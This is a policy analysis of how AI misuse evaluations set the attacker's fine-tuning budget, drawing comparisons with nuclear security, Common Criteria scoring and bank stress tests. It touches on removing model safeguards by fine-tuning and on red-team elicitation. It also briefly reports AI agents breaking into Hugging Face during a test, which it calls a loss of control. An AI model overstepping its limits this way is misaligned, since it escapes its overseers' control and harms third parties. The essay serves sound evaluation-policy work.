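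The draft is more precise about what happens after an attacker gains a capability. In one example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of a hacker's working time, so the hacker can carry out 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many attacks. If harm is proportional to the number of attacks, risk rises by the same factor. NIST warns that it may not be proportional, since the extra targets may be harder to break into, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. Assessors therefore have a starting formula for estimating harm from capability, but no similar formula for estimating capability from an attacker's money.

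#### Borrowing from red-teaming

NIST has more practical advice on red teams, the people who play the attacker to test a model's safeguards. It says developers should compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the team is weaker, developers can compensate by giving it more access to the model, dividing a hard task into parts or providing extra resources.

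The same idea would work for fine-tuning. Suppose the attacker has a year and the testers have three weeks. The developer could give the testers its own training system, data that an attacker would have to collect, and experts to write more of it. OpenAI gave its gpt-oss testers its training system but was weaker on data and experts. This help can stand in for an attacker's long preparation, although people would disagree about how much of it makes up for a missing year.

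NIST asks for better records of red-teaming than of capability testing. For each red-team exercise, the developer should record the team's resources, time and level of access. For a capability test, it should describe the method, including any fine-tuning, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. NIST's list of what to document for these tests doesn't separately mention what the testers spent or how far they fell short of the attacker. In the cyber appendix, NIST goes a little further and suggests that evaluators consider documenting or controlling their costs, partly to approximate what an attacker might pay. Adding the red-team items to the record for capability tests would be a small change to the draft, and would let a reader see the gap between testers and attackers that the developer is supposed to have allowed for.

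In February 2025 the UK's AISI also proposed core principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and in May it published an example safety case, a structured argument that such safeguards are good enough. This work is most useful for closed models, where the developer keeps control of the safeguards.

#### The margin again

NIST also suggests a margin of safety between the risk that a developer measures and the risk it expects in practice. The draft's glossary gives malicious actors' additional time, resources and knowledge as an example of what the margin might cover. The margin should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. For cyber tests, NIST suggests that developers estimate how much better people will get at using the model after release, and assume a larger gain if the model differs greatly from earlier ones. NIST says when to increase the margin but not by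 how much, so two developers could follow all of these suggestions and choose margins of two and fifteen points.

### How much of the procedure they specify

NAAIMES gives the most specific figures in the three documents, and they concern how evaluators should divide test questions. Evaluators might use two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. They should not look at the final part until they have finished adjusting. The Network calls failure to keep the data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. If testers keep changing the prompt until the model does better on the same questions they report, they can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to new ones.

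This advice makes scores from small tests less precise. Splitting AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks this way would leave 14 to 21 for the final score. If a model solves half of such tasks on average, its score from one pass through 20 of them has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. In the invented example, fine-tuning with $1 million instead of $10,000 added only eight points. The tester would need many more tasks, or repeated runs on the same tasks before and after fine-tuning, to be confident that the larger budget had helped. The Network accepts that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each part usually matters more.

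Other recent work also helps testers deal with this uncertainty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces AI 800-3, a report on making benchmark statistics more reliable. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. These resources let a tester find out more efficiently whether a score is reliable, but that score could still come from a test whose attacker budget was too low.

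#### The UK checklist

The AI Security Institute concentrates on sound experiments and thorough prompting. Its checklist for researchers covers choosing a baseline and a type of analysis, running a pilot study, and reporting techniques that failed as well as those that worked. It also covers fixing obvious failures, making sure the model has suitable tools, and trying every prompting technique that might help, including step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's early tests sometimes left out step-by-step reasoning, which a checklist like this would probably have caught.

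The institute's list of techniques includes prompts, outside tools, choosing the best of several answers, supporting software, and groups of model copies that criticise one another. Surprisingly, it doesn't include fine-tuning, although the research the institute appears to rely on for its claim about the value of elicitation included it among the methods. The list offers only examples and doesn't rule fine-tuning out. But a company that copied it would thoroughly test how a model responds to users' prompts without testing what someone with the weights could make it do by fine-tuning it.

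#### What the Network leaves out

NAAIMES covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out safeguard tests, agent tests, expert assessments, and uplift studies, which compare people who use a model with people who don't. Developers rely heavily on these methods when they assess misuse. In much of its work on gpt-oss, OpenAI had the model carry out hacking tasks as an agent. The Network chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run them first. That is sensible for its readers, but it makes the document a poor source for an attacker budget.

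Its definition of elicitation also allows for less effort than NIST's "maximize". The aim is to bring out a model's abilities to a level that suits the purpose of the evaluation, which need not be the upper limit. Someone testing a customer-service assistant has no reason to spend $1 million on elicitation. For a misuse test, the right level would depend on the attacker, so an evaluator following the document would need a description of the attacker from another source.

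The Network does want evaluators to report several things that affect the result, including how much reasoning the model could do, how many attempts it had, and whether its safeguards were on. Its glossary also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators write down, review and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they begin work on the model. An evaluator who included the attacker's budget in that plan could not quietly change it after seeing the scores. That would do what Zhang and METR want from developers, but the document doesn't list the budget among the things to preregister.

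#### Testing with little money

The Network leaves open whether a version of an evaluation that uses fewer resources can count as good practice, and which steps an evaluator with limited resources should put first. According to UK AISI's summary, the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security answers that evaluators should first work out whose decision they are informing and which results would change the next step, then start with light tests and go deeper if they see a warning sign. NIST likewise suggests starting with tests that need few resources, then running more demanding ones if the results are unclear or suggest a risk.

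Starting with the decision is sensible, but the light test is the weak point. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed far more often with 50 million tokens than with 2 million. A tester who stopped at 2 million could easily see no warning sign and have no reason to continue. A light test can safely rule out danger only if the tester has some idea of how fast the score rises with the token budget, which requires at least one large-budget test on a similar model.

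### Guidance since 2025

Much of NIST's published work on AI testing since the misuse draft has been about measurement in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on running benchmarks so that the results are valid and reproducible. The draft was open for comment until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), describes the draft's practices as voluntary and presents research on how reliably AI agents perform. NIST's AI 800-4 is about monitoring models after release.

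NIST's draft calls elicitation "performance optimisation", which sounds more like getting good results from a product than imitating an attacker. AI 800-2 also influenced the Network. NAAIMES built on it for three principles of test design: comparability, realism and cost control. In February, NIST (2026) said that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that experts reached the same view independently.

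CAISI still works on misuse. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, describes it as coordinating work across the government and assessing models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Those assessments also depend on assumptions about the attacker, whether or not CAISI publishes them. If CAISI described its assumptions in the general terms that AI 800-1 recommends to companies, developers could compare their own with them.

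In October 2026 AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier AI developers most urgently need, and its plans for developing them with industry and others. Some of these practices still have to be worked out. The Network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next round of best practice, which should bring its work closer to the cyber tests in which AISI found that the budget matters most.

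### Formal standards and industry guidance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee. National standards bodies send its experts, many of whom work for companies that the standards will affect. ISO standards typically take about three years from proposal to publication. A standard proposed when Anthropic published its 1% rule in 2023 would be due about now, two years after Anthropic dropped the rule. A standard that set a dollar figure would have trouble staying current, but one that specified how to describe an attacker and report the testers' effort might last longer.

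NIST is trying to speed up this process by preparing early texts, called zero drafts, for standards bodies to work from. In 2025 it asked for comments on the outline of a zero draft about testing AI systems, intended to fit with current and future ISO and IEC standards. The draft was planned as a general framework to help people design tests for particular systems. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a further NIST draft from August, in which organisations design assessments around their own objectives instead of all using the same test. That flexibility suits a framework meant to cover everything from statistical models to AI agents, but applied to misuse, it would again let the company choose the attacker.

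European standards could have more legal effect, because providers can use the Code to show compliance only until a harmonised European standard exists. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI, but it has worked mainly on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, rather than on general-purpose models. If they wrote a standard for evaluating the most capable models, they would have to decide whether to keep the Code's approach to elicitation or replace it with something more exact.

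Industry can publish advice faster because it doesn't need the agreement of national delegations. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has already published advice on threat scenarios that covers much of what NIST wants in a threat profile. The Forum's members would also be well placed to agree on a fine-tuning budget, because they know what their own training runs cost and achieved, but they would be setting the test that their own models have to pass.

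## Where has a public authority already fixed the attacker?

Testing institutes and standards bodies do not specify a fine-tuning budget for the attacker. Lawmakers in California and EU officials have set figures for fine-tuning, but those figures determine who is responsible for a modified model, not how strong an attacker the tests should assume. Most authorities that define an adversary work outside AI. The US nuclear regulator specifies the armed group that a power plant's guards must be able to hold off, evaluators of security products score the effort an attack would take, and central banks define the recession that banks must be able to survive.

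### Fine-tuning limits in AI law

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have regulated models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model, with a developer's full duties. After a smaller modification, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that the altered copy did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

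One could infer an attacker budget from these limits. The bill's figures for the original model imply a price of about $1 million per 10^24 operations, so 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million. An attacker with a seven-figure budget, like the one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, would have stayed well below that limit, so the original developer would have had to consider what such an attacker could turn its model into.

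But the bill did not set a level of effort for the tests. The developer had to describe in detail how its testing dealt with "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, adding tools and removing safeguards. A developer that tested with $10,000 of fine-tuning could have described that test fully, and any dispute would have been about whether $10,000 was reasonable care.

Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies also covers only those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which leaves out the fine-tuning most attackers could afford. The drafters probably meant the dollar figure to state the cost of reaching the compute limit, since excluding cheap fine-tuning would have defeated the purpose of the clause.

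Outsiders would have learned more about the attacker budget from two of the bill's lesser-known provisions than from its dollar figures. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, which for a fine-tuning test includes how much training it involved. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill did define a well-resourced adversary, with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources", but only for its cybersecurity rules, much as the EU Code does for criminals with a EUR 1 million budget.

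An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an earlier draft that counted a dangerous ability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning. That passage put no limit on the fine-tuning, so on its own it would have made the developer responsible whatever the attacker's budget. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the commentator thezvi, discusses another earlier draft, which drew the line between developers at a quarter of the original training compute. The original developer had to give people who modified its model enough information to work out whether they had crossed that line.

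#### The one-third rule

The European Commission also chose a fraction. Its 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the many modifiers who won't know the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 otherwise, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

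A modifier who crosses the threshold takes on documentation and copyright duties only for the modification. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, including notifying the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). The rule doesn't apply to the original provider. When a provider fine-tunes its own model, even after release, the law still treats it as the same model (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

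The Commission's threshold, a third of 10^25 operations, is about 3.3 × 10^24. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so a run that size would take more than 900,000 chip-hours. At $4.50 an hour, that comes to over $4 million, and the actual cost would be higher because chips run well below peak speed in real training. Zhang's criminal group couldn't afford it. By Davidson and colleagues' estimate of fine-tuning costs, the threshold is more than thirty times the size of a usual fine-tuning job.

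A modification can thus have a large effect while using little compute. Stripping out a model's safeguards, for example, takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the compute figure in the guidelines is an indicative rule of thumb for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could therefore, in principle, treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute. That would identify who is responsible for the new model, but it wouldn't establish how hard the original provider should test the old one.

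Four figures in this area look alike because each is a limit on further training. Only Anthropic's was about testing.

| Source of the limit | Limit | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | 1% of training cost | How much extra work to assume when judging whether a model is dangerous |
| Draft of SB 1047 | A quarter of the original training compute | Who counts as the developer |
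| SB 1047 as passed | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Who counts as the developer |
| European Commission guidelines | A third of the original training compute | Who counts as the provider |

Lawyers dividing responsibility have good reason to set the threshold high, because a low one would turn thousands of small firms that adapt models for their own customers into regulated providers. A tester has no such reason, because assuming a low-budget attacker helps only the developer.

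### Disclosure and audit

After his veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Senate Bill 53, which he signed that September, is meant to implement the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

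Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, and they must publish a report on each new model before releasing it. They must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53*. The public report must include the results of the developer's risk assessments and the role of any third-party evaluators. A developer that already includes this information in a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, meets this requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

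None of these duties mentions the attacker's resources, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A developer can publish a score without saying how much fine-tuning the model received before the test. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the framework must document how the developer's practices align with national and international standards. If NIST or ISO published a standard way to describe attackers, developers would have to document how their practices align with it. They can redact trade secrets and matters of cybersecurity or national security, though, and some would probably redact the attacker's budget on one of those grounds.

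New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 in requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Two other California measures concern who checks AI systems. SB 813 covers independent organisations that verify them, and AB 1405 covers the registration of AI auditors.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also relies on checking. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

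A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company didn't write. An auditor of dangerous-capability tests would today have only the company's own framework to check them against, so a clean audit would mean that the company had tested as hard as it said it would.

### The design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants in the United States, has described an attacker for the plants since the late 1970s. Its "design basis threat" is the attack that each plant must be ready to defend against, including the number of attackers, their training, and the weapons and tactics they could use. The plant's owner doesn't choose the attacker, but it writes a security plan to meet the threat, pays for the guards and barriers, and needs the NRC's approval before it can operate.

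The NRC publishes only an outline of this attacker. It treats the exact numbers as sensitive and gives them to the plants in confidence. In 2006, the outline described several well-trained and dedicated people with hand-carried weapons and help from a knowledgeable insider. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, is the best public account of how the NRC arrives at the numbers.

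NRC staff trained in threat assessment start from intelligence that other agencies collect. They screen each capability by asking which kinds of groups have used it, how often, how easily others could get it, and whether the target was as well guarded as a nuclear plant. They also ask whether the attack took place in a stable country or one with an active insurgency, because a group preparing an assault would find it harder to stay hidden in the United States. They send their recommendations to the five commissioners, who decide by majority vote.

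The design basis threat is deliberately weaker than the worst attack anyone could mount. Since 1967 the regulations have excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", a provision that NRC officials traced to fears that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. The threat also excludes attacks from the air, because the commissioners thought a private guard force couldn't reasonably stop one. Anthropic similarly left defence against states to its higher safety levels in 2023. A strong attacker may be real and still be excluded in this way, because the exclusion is a judgement about who is responsible for the defence.

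NRC staff review the threat twice a year but have seldom changed it. The agency added a vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993, one of them the bombing of the World Trade Center, and enlarged the threat in April 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress then listed factors the agency had to consider, and in 2007 the NRC revised the threat to include attackers who could work in several teams and enter at several points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

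#### What happened to the 2003 draft

In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and the affected states. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected in writing to parts of it. GAO compared the draft with the staff's recommendations and with what the commissioners approved.

| Element | Staff's starting point | Industry's objection | Result |
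|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Within the range of most known terrorist cells | Not among its main objections | As the staff recommended |
| Vehicle bomb | A large increase | Rare in practice, and some sites lacked room for the barriers | The smaller size the industry proposed |
| Weapons | A longer list | Too costly to defend against, or typical of an enemy state | Staff dropped several and the commissioners dropped two more |
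| Violent insider | Included | No cost-effective defence | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by vetting employees |

In its objections, the industry estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site initially and up to $2 million a year after that. The staff kept at least one weapon the industry had opposed, because terrorists had used it widely since the 1970s, but the commissioners removed it. According to the staff, one of the two weapons the commissioners removed had been found in caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured training videos.

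NRC officials told the auditors that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. GAO concluded that the process "created the appearance" of changes based on what the industry thought it could manage. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, alleging "inappropriate influence". GAO's more cautious version fits the evidence better, since the staff also rejected some of the industry's requests. But to finish sooner, the NRC had allowed the same people to analyse intelligence and hear the industry's objections during the same months, so nobody could reliably separate the two influences afterwards.

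GAO objected to the commissioners' lack of written criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, not to their weighing cost. Without such criteria, outsiders couldn't tell why a particular weapon had been dropped. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. GAO still recommended that the agency write criteria, and that an office other than the threat assessment staff collect the industry's views. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed, though its officials said they would keep the initial intelligence analysis separate from contacts with industry in future.

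Two public authorities can also describe different attackers based on similar evidence. The Energy Department has its own design basis threat for its nuclear sites, which drew on intelligence similar to the NRC's but included weapons that the NRC had left out. The gap mattered most at two private plants that make fuel for the Navy's reactors. POGO's *GAO Report* claims that these plants held the same highly enriched uranium as the weapons sites but prepared for about half as many attackers. GAO later urged the two agencies to adopt a common threat. World Nuclear News' *GAO calls for standardized security at US nuclear sites* reports that both the NRC and the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons sites disagreed, and that the NRC argued the facilities were of different types.

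#### Playing the attacker

An official description of the attacker is of little use unless someone tests defenses against it. The NRC tests nuclear plants with "force-on-force" exercises, in which a trained team stages mock assaults and tries to reach equipment whose loss would release radiation. The team may use only the number of attackers, weapons and tactics specified in the design basis threat.

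Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants, and that guards at 27 of them failed to stop mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. Edwin Lyman works on nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised the agency. He writes that plants failed despite strengthening their security before the tests, and that the industry responded by pressing the NRC to end the programme. The NRC ended it that summer, then reinstated it after dissenting staff went to the press. The industry proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Lyman believes the agency was about to accept when the attacks of September 2001 made that politically impossible.

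In 2005 Congress put the exercises into law. The statute (U.S. Code, 2014) requires the NRC to evaluate each relevant site at least once every three years, with exercises that simulate the design basis threat as closely as practicable. It also requires the agency to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

Government testers also made mistakes. Each site knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and at the exercises GAO watched, the attack usually came soon after the agreed window opened. In one case, the guards may have learned the planned scenario beforehand. Yet the exercises exposed weaknesses. At one plant, some or all of the mock attackers got into the protected area in all three scenarios. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant then passed a second test. Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5% to 10% of plants a year.

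#### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency would stop running the mock attacks by 2028. Plants will then lead the exercises while the agency observes. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) quotes Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, who says the agency will still choose the target within the plant, while the owner will have some say in the planning. He argues that this will make the exercises more realistic, because owners know their buildings better than the NRC does. According to an NRC fact sheet (2026), the agency also keeps the authority to review and approve the scenarios.

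The NRC will also stop labeling exercise outcomes "effective" or "ineffective", and Groom hopes this will lead both sides to concentrate on learning. Annual inspection hours for these exercises will fall from 287 to between 149 and 170. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the cut in resources for all security inspections at about half.

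Lyman calls the industry's request to run its own exercises "legally dubious", given the 2005 law. The NRC could answer that watching a plant's exercise is one way to evaluate the plant, and the statute lets the agency judge what it must do about conflicts of interest. Nuclear News presents the phase-out as a staff recommendation, but Lyman writes that the staff never offered the commissioners that option.

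A broader proposal followed in June. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) responds to an order from President Trump to reduce unnecessary burdens and concentrate on credible risks, and estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. Some spent fuel storage sites away from operating reactors would no longer have to defend against the design basis threat, because the NRC reasons that fuel in sealed casks is much less dangerous than a running reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule would also excuse guards from preventing some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says in the agency's announcement that the existing rules reflect past threats and technologies.

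If the critics have read the proposal correctly, the NRC could make the test easier to pass without changing the attacker, by changing what counts as a successful attack. METR raised the same problem when it complained about OpenAI's unpublished thresholds.

#### Guards and weights

Nuclear exercises test a plant's defences, whereas dangerous-capability tests measure what an attacker could do with the model. If the NRC assumes a stronger attacker, a plant can hire guards and build walls. The developer of an open-weight model can't add protections after release, so its main choice is whether to release the model at all. Assuming a stronger attacker therefore has higher stakes for the AI company, which would probably object at least as strongly as the nuclear industry does.

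Ten people with rifles are about as dangerous to a nuclear plant now as they were a decade ago, but a million dollars of fine-tuning buys more every year as chips get cheaper and methods improve. If an AI regulator revised its definition of the attacker as rarely as the NRC has, that definition would soon be out of date.

Both kinds of regulator have little direct evidence, though. Intelligence on attacks against nuclear plants was so scarce that the NRC's staff had to extrapolate from attacks on other targets, such as the Moscow theatre that Chechen fighters seized in 2002. The staff still produced a figure for the number of attackers that intelligence officials could examine, and those officials had no information that contradicted it. Regulators can therefore define an official attacker from limited evidence, although the definition will be uncertain.

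### Scoring an attack in the Common Criteria

Makers of smart cards, firewalls and other security products can have them certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard. Evaluators use its companion methodology to estimate the effort an attack requires, adding up points for five factors. They then compare the total with the level of resistance the maker has claimed, so the assumed attacker can differ between products.

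| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layperson | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for closely guarded design details |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for access that is difficult to get |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several kinds of custom-built equipment |

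Under the methodology, an attack that scores up to 9 needs an attacker with only basic potential. Scores of 10 to 13 correspond to "enhanced-basic" potential, 14 to 19 to moderate, and 20 to 24 to high. A product earns the highest resistance rating only if every workable attack the evaluators know of scores 25 or more.

Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) three weeks (4), with some restricted information (3), easy access to the product (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 18, so the attack requires a moderate attacker. If somebody then publishes a tool that lets a proficient person (3) do the job in a week (1) with an ordinary computer (0), the attack scores 8, and the unchanged product no longer resists even a basic attacker.

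The same scale can be roughly applied to attacks on an open-weight model. Opportunity and knowledge of the product both score zero because the weights are public. Removing refusals might take a proficient person a few days with rented chips, for a total of about 8. Giving the model real skill in biology might take experts in several fields about three months with the same chips, for a total of 22. Tse and colleagues' ordinary users and professional teams sit roughly at the two ends of that range. These scores are only a reader's estimate, but they show how a scale can describe skill, time and access without converting them into dollars.

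Governments and industry share the choice of attacker. A group of users, makers and officials can write a "protection profile" that sets the required resistance for a type of product. Without one, the maker proposes the level, and a buyer decides whether it is enough. A licensed laboratory does the testing, usually at the maker's expense, and a national certification body reviews the work. The general standard changes slowly, with major editions in 2006 and 2022. For smart cards, European laboratories, makers and certifiers maintain a separate scoring guide and update it as new attacks appear, so estimates of difficulty can change while the scoring method stays the same.

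Certification has missed serious flaws. In 2024 researchers at NinjaLab, a French security company, showed they could extract secret keys from widely used Infineon security chips. They reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The evaluators had rightly assumed an attacker with great skill and plenty of time, but that assumption didn't ensure they would think of the attack themselves.

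The scoring also runs in the wrong direction for an AI assessor. An evaluator finds an attack and then asks how much effort it took, whereas an AI assessor starts with an amount of effort and has to predict what it would achieve, which is harder. Adding points also lets more time make up for less expertise, but a team without good biological data may get nowhere however long it trains the model.

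### The supervisor's recession

Bank supervisors decide how bad the assumed conditions must be, though they face no attacker. In the United States, the Federal Reserve writes a severe recession scenario every year and uses its own models and the banks' data to estimate how much each large bank would lose. These estimates help set how much capital each bank must hold. The 2025 scenario had unemployment rising to 10% and house prices falling by a third. Congress made these tests a legal requirement in 2010, after the financial crisis.

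The European Union splits the work differently. Its supervisors write a common scenario about every two years, the banks calculate their own losses under a shared method, and the supervisors challenge the results. This resembles an arrangement where a public body sets the attacker and each developer does its own fine-tuning. A scenario that is too mild can miss a bank's weaknesses. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 but needed a government rescue that October. It held many euro-area government bonds, and the test had not assumed that a euro-area government might fail to repay its debt.

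The worst failure came from the stress test that the US regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ran before 2008, using published rules and a fixed model. Both companies still met their capital requirements in mid-2008, a few months before the government had to take control of them. Three Federal Reserve economists, Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, later found that the regulator had never updated the model's estimates as the mortgage market changed, and had assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

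Banks also respond to the test itself. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found that banks subject to the Fed's test raised their capital ratios in the quarter when it began and let them slip back afterwards. The test's timing limits such moves, because the Fed uses each bank's position at the end of December but publishes the scenario in February, too late for the bank to rearrange its holdings for that year's test.

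For years the Fed kept the details of its models secret for a similar reason. It feared that banks would all choose the same assets, the ones whose risk its models underestimated. Banks objected that they couldn't contest capital requirements based on a secret calculation, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and to take comments on its scenarios before using them. This would give banks a fairer chance to object and let outsiders look for errors, but it would also make the test easier to prepare for.

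A published fine-tuning budget would create the same temptation. A developer that knew the official test stopped after 10,000 training steps could design safeguards to last for 10,000 steps and have no reason to find out what happened at 20,000. A secret budget, or one that changed each year, would be harder to design against. But unlike a recession, which doesn't target the weakest banks, attackers can compare every open-weight model and choose the one whose safeguards fail most easily, so they could exploit any gap developers had left just beyond the published limit.

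Supervisors can also rewrite their recession scenario every year, because a new scenario means running the same loan data through the models again. A new fine-tuning budget would require every developer to train its models again before release. A bank that does badly can raise capital or pay smaller dividends the following year, but a developer has no similar remedy once it has released a model's weights.

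## Do conflicts of interest rule developers out?

When the NRC proposed in 2003 that nuclear plants defend against a stronger attacker, the industry objected that it would cost too much. An AI developer that sets its own attacker budget has a similar interest in assuming a weaker attacker, and can do so without anyone's agreement. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

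The full argument has three premises: a smaller budget makes a model look safer, a developer gains when its model looks safer, and outsiders can't check whether the budget was reasonable. If all three hold, developers will tend to choose budgets that are too low, even if nobody is dishonest. A team short of time can skip collecting expert data, or decide that a rich attacker is unlikely, and each decision may look sensible.

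Each premise is partly true. Together they make a strong case against letting a developer choose the attacker budget in private after seeing some results, but a much weaker case against involving the developer at all.

### When a bigger budget helps the developer

When a developer measures its own model against a fixed threshold, more effort usually brings the score closer to the threshold. But developers also compare their models with rivals' models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model scores 63% after $1 million of fine-tuning, and a rival's model scores 57% as released. The new model seems to add six points to what attackers can already get. If the developer also spends $1 million fine-tuning the rival's model and raises its score to 62%, the new model adds only one point. A developer trying to show that its release changes little should therefore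 want a generous budget for the rival's model. OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss, which made its own case harder in this respect.

A company can also skew comparisons with human experts. If it treats expert performance as the threshold for danger, it can make its model look weaker by giving the experts more time or better tools than the model gets.

A large budget also makes a reassuring result more convincing. In the earlier invented example, the score rose four points with every tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, a model that scored 40% at $10,000 would need $1 billion of fine-tuning to reach the 60% threshold. Its developer would lose nothing by assuming a $1 million attacker and could advertise how hard it had tested. A developer whose model scored 55% at $10,000 would have a reason to stop there. A company's choice of a large budget for a model far from the threshold is therefore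 little evidence of what it will do with a model that is close.

Some developers might even want the official budget to be too high. A rule could require every developer to assume a well-funded attacker who has the model's weights, but let developers count their security as a safeguard. A company that keeps its models on its own servers could comply with that rule, while a competitor that publishes weights might have to stop releasing them.

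### What a developer risks by testing lightly

A light test can speed up a release immediately, while any penalty comes later, if it comes at all. The EU could fine the company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion up to EUR 600 million. If a two-week delay cost the company a tenth of its revenue for those weeks, it would lose about EUR 77 million. The fine alone would justify that delay only if the company saw more than a 13% chance of paying the maximum. A three-month delay would cost EUR 500 million at the same rate, and the chance would have to exceed 83%. A breach would also be hard to prove, so fines probably deter light testing less than their size suggests.

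Lawsuits put some pressure on developers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called that incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. That suit followed public failures, but a test with too small an attacker budget may never cause a visible incident. If it does, a court may struggle to trace the harm back to the budget.

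Developers sometimes report results that go against their interests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated its ASL-3 protections, which included measures to stop the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company calling this a "precautionary and provisional action" and attributing it to improvements in the model's knowledge of the subject. In a later report, Anthropic similarly explains that the model was doing better on the company's evaluations. The finding required extra safeguards, but Anthropic could still sell the model. The same finding could stop an open-weight release, so a company planning to publish weights has a stronger reason to avoid it.

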